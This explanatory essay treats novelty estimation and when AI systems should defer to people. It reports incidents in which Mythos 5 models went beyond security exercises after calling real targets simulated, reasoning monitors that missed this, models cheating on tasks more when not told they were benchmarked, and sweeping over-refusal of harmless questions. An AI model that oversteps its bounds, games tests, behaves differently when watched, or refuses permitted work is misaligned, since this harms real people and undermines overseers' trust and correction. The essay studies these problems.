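Anthropic described the first three incidents in July as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In one experiment, Anthropic added signs of a real system to the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent of them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from pursuing the plan by its original route. Better forecasts would therefore not have been enough to keep the model within the exercise, because its actions barely depended on them.

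The error can also mislead a second system that checks the first. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the AISI case. In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people affected were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it said that going ahead would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

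Such repeats are useful for studying a model's reasoning, but they can't measure how often it mistakes reality for a simulation, because the environment in a repeat really is simulated. Anthropic's own repeats have the same limitation. In them, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

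### Suspecting a test

The models in these incidents assigned too little probability to the description of their situation being wrong. A model can also make the opposite error, by assigning too much probability to an ordinary request being a test.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows more awareness of testing than its predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in Anthropic's system card, which reports a model's pre-release tests. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

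Every transcript came from a test, so the model was right each time it suspected one, and these results don't show that its suspicion was excessive. To judge that, we would need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 were a test, only about one suspicion in 230 would be correct, even though it suspected 43 per cent of tests. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, every suspicion would be correct.

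Cheema points out that the figures also don't measure how suspicion changes the model's behaviour. A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) gives some evidence. It used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The task offered an obvious way to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when one line was added to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

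If suspecting a test has the same effect as being told about one, false suspicions would make Fable 5.2 more honest in ordinary use, and it would behave worst when it was sure that nobody was testing it. In the security incidents, by contrast, the models were less careful when they described the situation as a simulation, since a simulated target has no owner to harm. The effect of doubting that a situation is real therefore depends on what the model thinks is happening instead. The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice withdrew an earlier title that called the model paranoid.

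A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also be stronger than its written reasoning suggests. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 had already found significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always state.

Mythos 5.2 also overestimates novelty in research. According to the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise with expert teams and overrated how much minor variations added to existing work. In the terms used for the bird log, it drew its types too finely and counted a variation on a known idea as a new one.

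### A power cut in San Francisco

A system can correctly recognise an unusual situation and still cause trouble if many such situations arise at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

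Waymo explained in a blog post three days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. A spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog that delayed some replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. It said it would adapt them to its current scale and planned to give the cars information about power cuts. Companies rarely report uneventful encounters along with failures, as Waymo did here by including the 7,000 crossings.

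The cars already had a rule for a dark signal, but it was unusual for so many to be dark at once. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 crossings a day and one signal in 10,000 is dark, so that staff expect ten requests a day. If dark signals occurred independently, a day with 30 or more requests would come less than once in a million days. But a single power cut can darken hundreds of signals together, so staff could know the average rate exactly and still be unable to predict such a day from it.

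How long a car waits for an answer from staff also depends on how many other cars are asking. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait half an hour. A check that takes a few seconds on a normal day can then block a junction. Testing a rule for stopping or asking on one car at a time would not reveal this delay.

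### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to measure, before a failure occurs, how much of a system's work will fall in situations that its data hardly cover. The method divides situations into states and sets a threshold τ, the minimum number of examples each state should have. The blind-spot mass is the total true probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the sample. At τ = 1, it is the missing mass.

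They applied the measure to wrist sensors that recognise what the wearer is doing. Their own dataset has 1,674 short recordings, called windows, of 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. They also used 1,533 five-second windows from two people in the public PAMAP2 dataset, and 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With a threshold of 5, they report a blind-spot mass of 0.949 both for the admissions and for their own sensor data when divided into very fine states. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

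The blind-spot mass for the sensor data depends almost entirely on how finely the states are divided. A state below the threshold contains at most four windows. If the 12 activities were the only states, at most 48 of the 1,674 windows could fall below it, so the blind-spot mass as the paper calculates it could not exceed 0.03. To reach 0.949, the paper must have divided the same recordings into at least about 400 states, using finer measures of the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.

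The same limit applies to PAMAP2, where they describe three levels of detail:

| What defines a state | Number of states | Highest possible blind-spot mass at a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 0.04 |
| Activity and tilt | 44 | 0.11 |
| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 0.20 |

The match between the sensor and hospital figures is therefore weak evidence of a general property. Different tilt and intensity ranges would have changed the sensor figure, and a larger sample of admissions would probably have lowered the hospital figure.

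Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated their results by treating each state's share of the sample as its true probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero.

Good's formula corrects this. Its estimates for states seen zero to four times add up to the share of observations in states seen one to five times. The leave-one-out argument gives the same result, since an observation from a state seen five times has only four others like it. For the hospital, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions were in states seen at most four times. The other 14 admissions can include at most one state seen exactly five times, so the Good-Turing figure is either 0.949 or 0.967. The correction is small here but matters most at low thresholds, where unseen states make up more of the total.

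A large blind-spot mass also doesn't imply poor performance. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in well-covered and poorly covered states, weighted by their probabilities, so the "coverage-imposed" ceiling that Pal and colleagues describe is low only if accuracy in the poorly covered states is low. A network that has learnt to recognise walking at one tilt may well recognise it at a slightly different one. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time in well-covered states and 90 per cent in the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 90 per cent at a blind-spot mass of 0.949.

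The measure is more useful for deciding what data to collect, since it can be broken down by state and weighted by the harm an error would cause. In an example with a threshold of 150 windows, walking contributes nothing because it has 307. Forward and backward falls have 122 each and the highest weight, and they contribute more than climbing or descending stairs.

Even a correctly calculated Good-Turing estimate would apply only to the population sampled. Pal and colleagues' definition assumes independent draws from the situations the system will meet in use. But the PAMAP2 windows last five seconds and start every 2.5, so neighbouring windows share half their data. A state that occurred only once in a recording can then appear in two windows and no longer count as a singleton, which lowers the estimate. All the windows also come from two people, so the estimate applies to the next window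 from those two, not to the first from a new wearer.

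## How cautious to be when deployment is novel

A new-type probability matters most when somebody has to decide whether a system may act alone or should ask for help. Suppose asking costs c whatever the input turns out to be. Acting alone costs nothing extra on familiar types, but on new types it adds an expected loss of Λ compared with asking. If the next input is of a new type with probability p, acting alone adds pΛ on average, so the system should ask when

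pΛ > c

With a loss of 1,000 and an asking cost of 5, the system should ask whenever p is above 0.005.

After 100,000 observations in the 300-type example, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions. The Pitman-Yor forecast of 0.016 implies an average loss of 16 from acting alone, so the system should ask, while the Dirichlet forecast of 0.0014 implies a loss of 1.4, so it should act. Acting loses 11 more per input than asking if the Pitman-Yor forecast is right, whereas asking loses 3.6 more than acting if the Dirichlet forecast is right. Someone who thinks the two priors equally likely should therefore ask.

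The rule assumes that the helper always prevents the extra loss. If the helper prevents only half of it, the probability needed to justify asking doubles to 0.01.

### Before and after the input arrives

The forecast describes the next input before anyone has seen it, so it can guide decisions people must make in advance, such as how many helpers to employ or whether to send a robot out without a supervisor. Once the input arrives, Bayes' rule turns the forecast into a posterior probability for that input, which replaces p in the decision rule.

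With the same costs, a system using the Pitman-Yor forecast should ask unless the input fits the known types at least 3.2 times as well as a new type. A system using the Dirichlet forecast should ask only if the input fits a new type at least 3.5 times as well as the known types. A clear enough input can therefore reverse the decision based on either forecast alone.

A weak detector may not reverse it. The detector in the earlier example flags 40 per cent of new inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones. At a forecast of 0.016, an unflagged input still has a 1 per cent chance of being new, twice the level that justifies asking. Asking only about flagged inputs would cost nearly 10 per input, compared with 5 for always asking. At a forecast of 0.0014, the same detector is worth using because it reduces the average cost from 1.4 to about 1.1.

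The two probabilities also provide a check on each other, because the posteriors should average to the forecast over many inputs. If they average 0.05 when the forecast was 0.0014, either the forecast or the detector is wrong, or the setting has changed.

### How the oversight bill grows

Suppose the detector is perfect and every new type prompts one question, after which the system knows how to handle that type. The number of questions then equals the number of new types. It grows as n^d under a Pitman-Yor process with positive d and as log n under a Dirichlet process. For the 300-type example, the expected numbers are:

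| Observations | Questions, Pitman-Yor | Questions, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 688 | 316 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2,177 | 332 |
| Total | 2,865 | 648 |

At 5 per question, the questions cost about 14,300 and 3,200 in total. Going from 100,000 observations to a million would add about 6,900 questions under Pitman-Yor and about 330 under Dirichlet.

The number of questions per observation falls over time under both priors, so the workload falls if traffic is steady. If traffic doubles every year, the annual number of questions eventually grows by 41 per cent a year under Pitman-Yor with d = 0.5, but stays level under Dirichlet.

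False alarms can outnumber the questions prompted by genuine novelty. A detector that flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs would add about 4,800 questions between 1,000 and 100,000 observations, and this number grows in proportion to the number of observations. Genuine questions would outnumber false alarms at 100,000 observations only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.6 per cent under Pitman-Yor and 0.14 per cent under Dirichlet.

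### The risk left after trouble-free testing

A system that passes every test can still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.003. If each failure loses 1,000, the expected loss from acting alone is at most 3 per use, which is less than the loss from asking. But at a failure rate of 0.003, 100,000 uses would still produce about 300 failures.

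Species estimates address the related question of how likely the next use is to involve something untested. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A type might be a part of the code that an input exercises. If any failure would count as a new type, then after a run with no failures, the probability that the next input reveals a new type is an upper limit on the probability that it causes a failure.

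This limit can be very loose. If 1,000 clean tests covered 300 types, the Pitman-Yor forecast puts the probability of an untested type at 0.158, far above the 0.003 from counting failures. The limit is tighter if we assume that each type is either always safe or always harmful, and that new types are harmful no more often than tested ones. With 300 safe types, the harmful share is then below about 1 per cent, so the risk per use is below about 0.0016. The next 99,000 uses could still include up to 29 harmful types under Pitman-Yor, or up to 6 under Dirichlet. The calculation is too optimistic if rare situations are more dangerous than common ones, as they may well be in driving.

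All these figures assume that tests are independent. In many modern fuzzers they aren't, because the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations on it. One discovery therefore makes others more likely, as in the urn with triggering. In 2021, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them could stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

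Clean tests are also weak evidence if a system behaves differently when tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

### Which counts to use in a new setting

When a system moves to a new setting, its list of known types is still useful, but the training counts no longer show how often new types will appear. That rate can be estimated from a fresh log as the number of types that occur exactly once in the log and never in training, divided by the log's length. The leave-one-out argument still works, because an item removed from the log would be new to the system exactly when it belongs to one of these types. Only the new log has to be exchangeable.

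Suppose the training data contain 100,000 observations and 145 singletons (types seen only once). The first 200 observations in the new setting include 20 types that occur once there and never in training. The estimated probability that the next observation is a new type is 20/200, or 0.10, so the system should ask. Pooling the two logs would give at most 165/100,200, or 0.0016, and the system would act alone. With only 200 observations, the typical error could be as large as about 0.055, but subtracting that still leaves 0.045, far above the threshold of 0.005.

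The new log needs about 600 observations, all of known types, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a new type is below 0.005. Asking about every input until the log reaches that size would cost 3,000.

The log should also include a random sample of the cases in which the system acted alone. If people label only the cases the system referred to them, the count will omit new types that the detector missed.

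### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The deferral rule assigns a value to each loss, but an agent cannot recover from some mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why trial and error cannot work in such cases. An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell from its observations which is which. Guaranteeing good results therefore requires another source of information, such as a mentor.

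Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that combines a mentor with worst-case planning. It starts with a probability for every world model in a large set and updates these probabilities as it observes. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95 per cent.
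2. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest reward is highest, or lets the mentor choose the action.

The agent is more likely to defer when its models suggest that the mentor could earn much more than this worst-case value. It always defers if the worst case is zero for every policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of unprecedented event. This holds even if the designers can't define the event, as long as a program could recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

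The proof uses a "doomed" version of the true world, which is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so if β is high enough, the doomed version stays among the models the agent considers, and the agent either avoids the event or defers.

β may have to be very close to 1. If the true world has prior probability w and its doomed version is c times as probable, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(cw). With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, setting β = 0.99 gives no guarantee, and keeping the chance to at most 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help by raising the probability of the true world.

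The safety guarantee requires the agent's set of models to include correct models of the world and of the mentor's policy. In general, no computer could carry out the agent's calculation. The guarantee applies to beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new disaster may also avoid new successes.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the world models with a measure of similarity. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it at all T steps.

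They first prove that asking for help can be hopeless even with a perfect mentor. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe does too. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. With suitable constants, each wrong guess carries no more than a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, yet the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is only about 1 in 77,000.

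The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. The agent occasionally asks at random to learn the policy. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already given the action the agent plans to take for a close enough input. The agent's total extra risk over the mentor's then falls to zero as the number of steps T grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

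The agent may need to ask many more questions when inputs are complex. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that is 100,000 questions when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual agent might need far fewer. The distance between inputs must also reflect danger. If a network gives two objects the same features but they require different actions, the second assumption fails.

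The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that they can change permanently and never reset. The agent's average shortfall per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. These guarantees are weak if the mentor performs poorly, and they depend on the assumption that help is always available.

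### How well current models abstain

Language models can ask for help by declining to answer or requesting more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lacked a definite answer. One question gave the dose of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asked how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average in the two models studied, even though it improved their answers. These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

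The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later models had the same problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions with missing information. Simple reinforcement learning raised the rate for one Qwen3 model from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. The trained model's reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases, so it still answered some questions that it had recognised as unanswerable.

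Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training models to classify a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. Models that classified it as unanswerable had to stop. The training also penalised abstaining on answerable questions, since otherwise a model could succeed by never answering.

Missing information is different from novelty, and a question about an invented term comes closer to a new type. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 such terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The table shows how often some of their 23 models treated invented terms as real:

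| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash made the error nearly seven times as often when asked what a term meant as when asked whether it existed. The model could usually recognise an unfamiliar term, but often didn't when the question assumed it was real. Web search often helps, according to Jung and Gonen, though it may be unavailable in private or restricted settings.

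The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success came from general caution. Across models and kinds of question, abstention on invented terms correlated strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A model may therefore have trouble distinguishing a type it has seen a few times from one it has never seen.

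A test that penalizes errors shows the trade-off between answering and abstaining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering.

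Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 11 per cent wrong and abstained or was partly right on the rest. These figures imply that it got about 59 per cent of all questions right and 5 per cent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68 per cent, but its score of 46 implies that it got 22 per cent wrong.

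Fable 5.1 is the more useful of the two only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate, but it scored no higher than 46, so it got at most 48 per cent of all questions right.

### When caution does more harm than good

Making a model more cautious in general can make it useless for ordinary requests. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that altered models' internal activity to encourage abstention. On three sets of questions where abstaining was appropriate, the models abstained 88 to 98 per cent of the time. But they also abstained 64 to 90 per cent of the time in everyday conversation, compared with 8 to 14 per cent before the change. One model answered "Hey man, what's up?"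 by objecting that there was no earlier conversation or context.

Safeguards against misuse can also be too broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. The refusals came from rules about dangerous subjects, not from a response to novelty, but they show that restricting a whole subject also blocks harmless requests. Passing a request to another model often does less harm than refusing it. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, an older Claude model answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its place.

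Extreme pessimism can fail for agents too. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent avoids the most extreme pessimism by ignoring the least probable models.

Much novelty is also harmless. A recoloured ball in a video game may be a new type to the agent but behave exactly like the old one. If only one new type in ten can cause the loss of 1,000, the expected extra loss from a new type is 100, and the system should ask only if p exceeds 0.05. It should then act without asking under both forecasts in the example, 0.016 and 0.0014. Where the model puts probability matters as well as how much, because a system that can identify which new types are likely to be dangerous can ask only about those.

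Asking also takes longer when helpers are busy, as in the Waymo case, and waits grow long even while helpers can answer questions faster than they arrive. In a standard queueing model, if a helper can answer ten questions a minute and five arrive per minute, each question takes an average of 12 seconds to be answered, including the wait. The average rises to one minute when nine arrive per minute and to ten minutes when 9.9 arrive.

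If a backlog raises the loss from asking for help from 5 to 50, the probability needed to justify asking rises from 0.005 to 0.05. Helpers should then answer the questions with the largest expected loss, pΛ, first, and systems with smaller expected losses should act alone. A system that needs help but can't wait safely needs another option, such as stopping somewhere safe.
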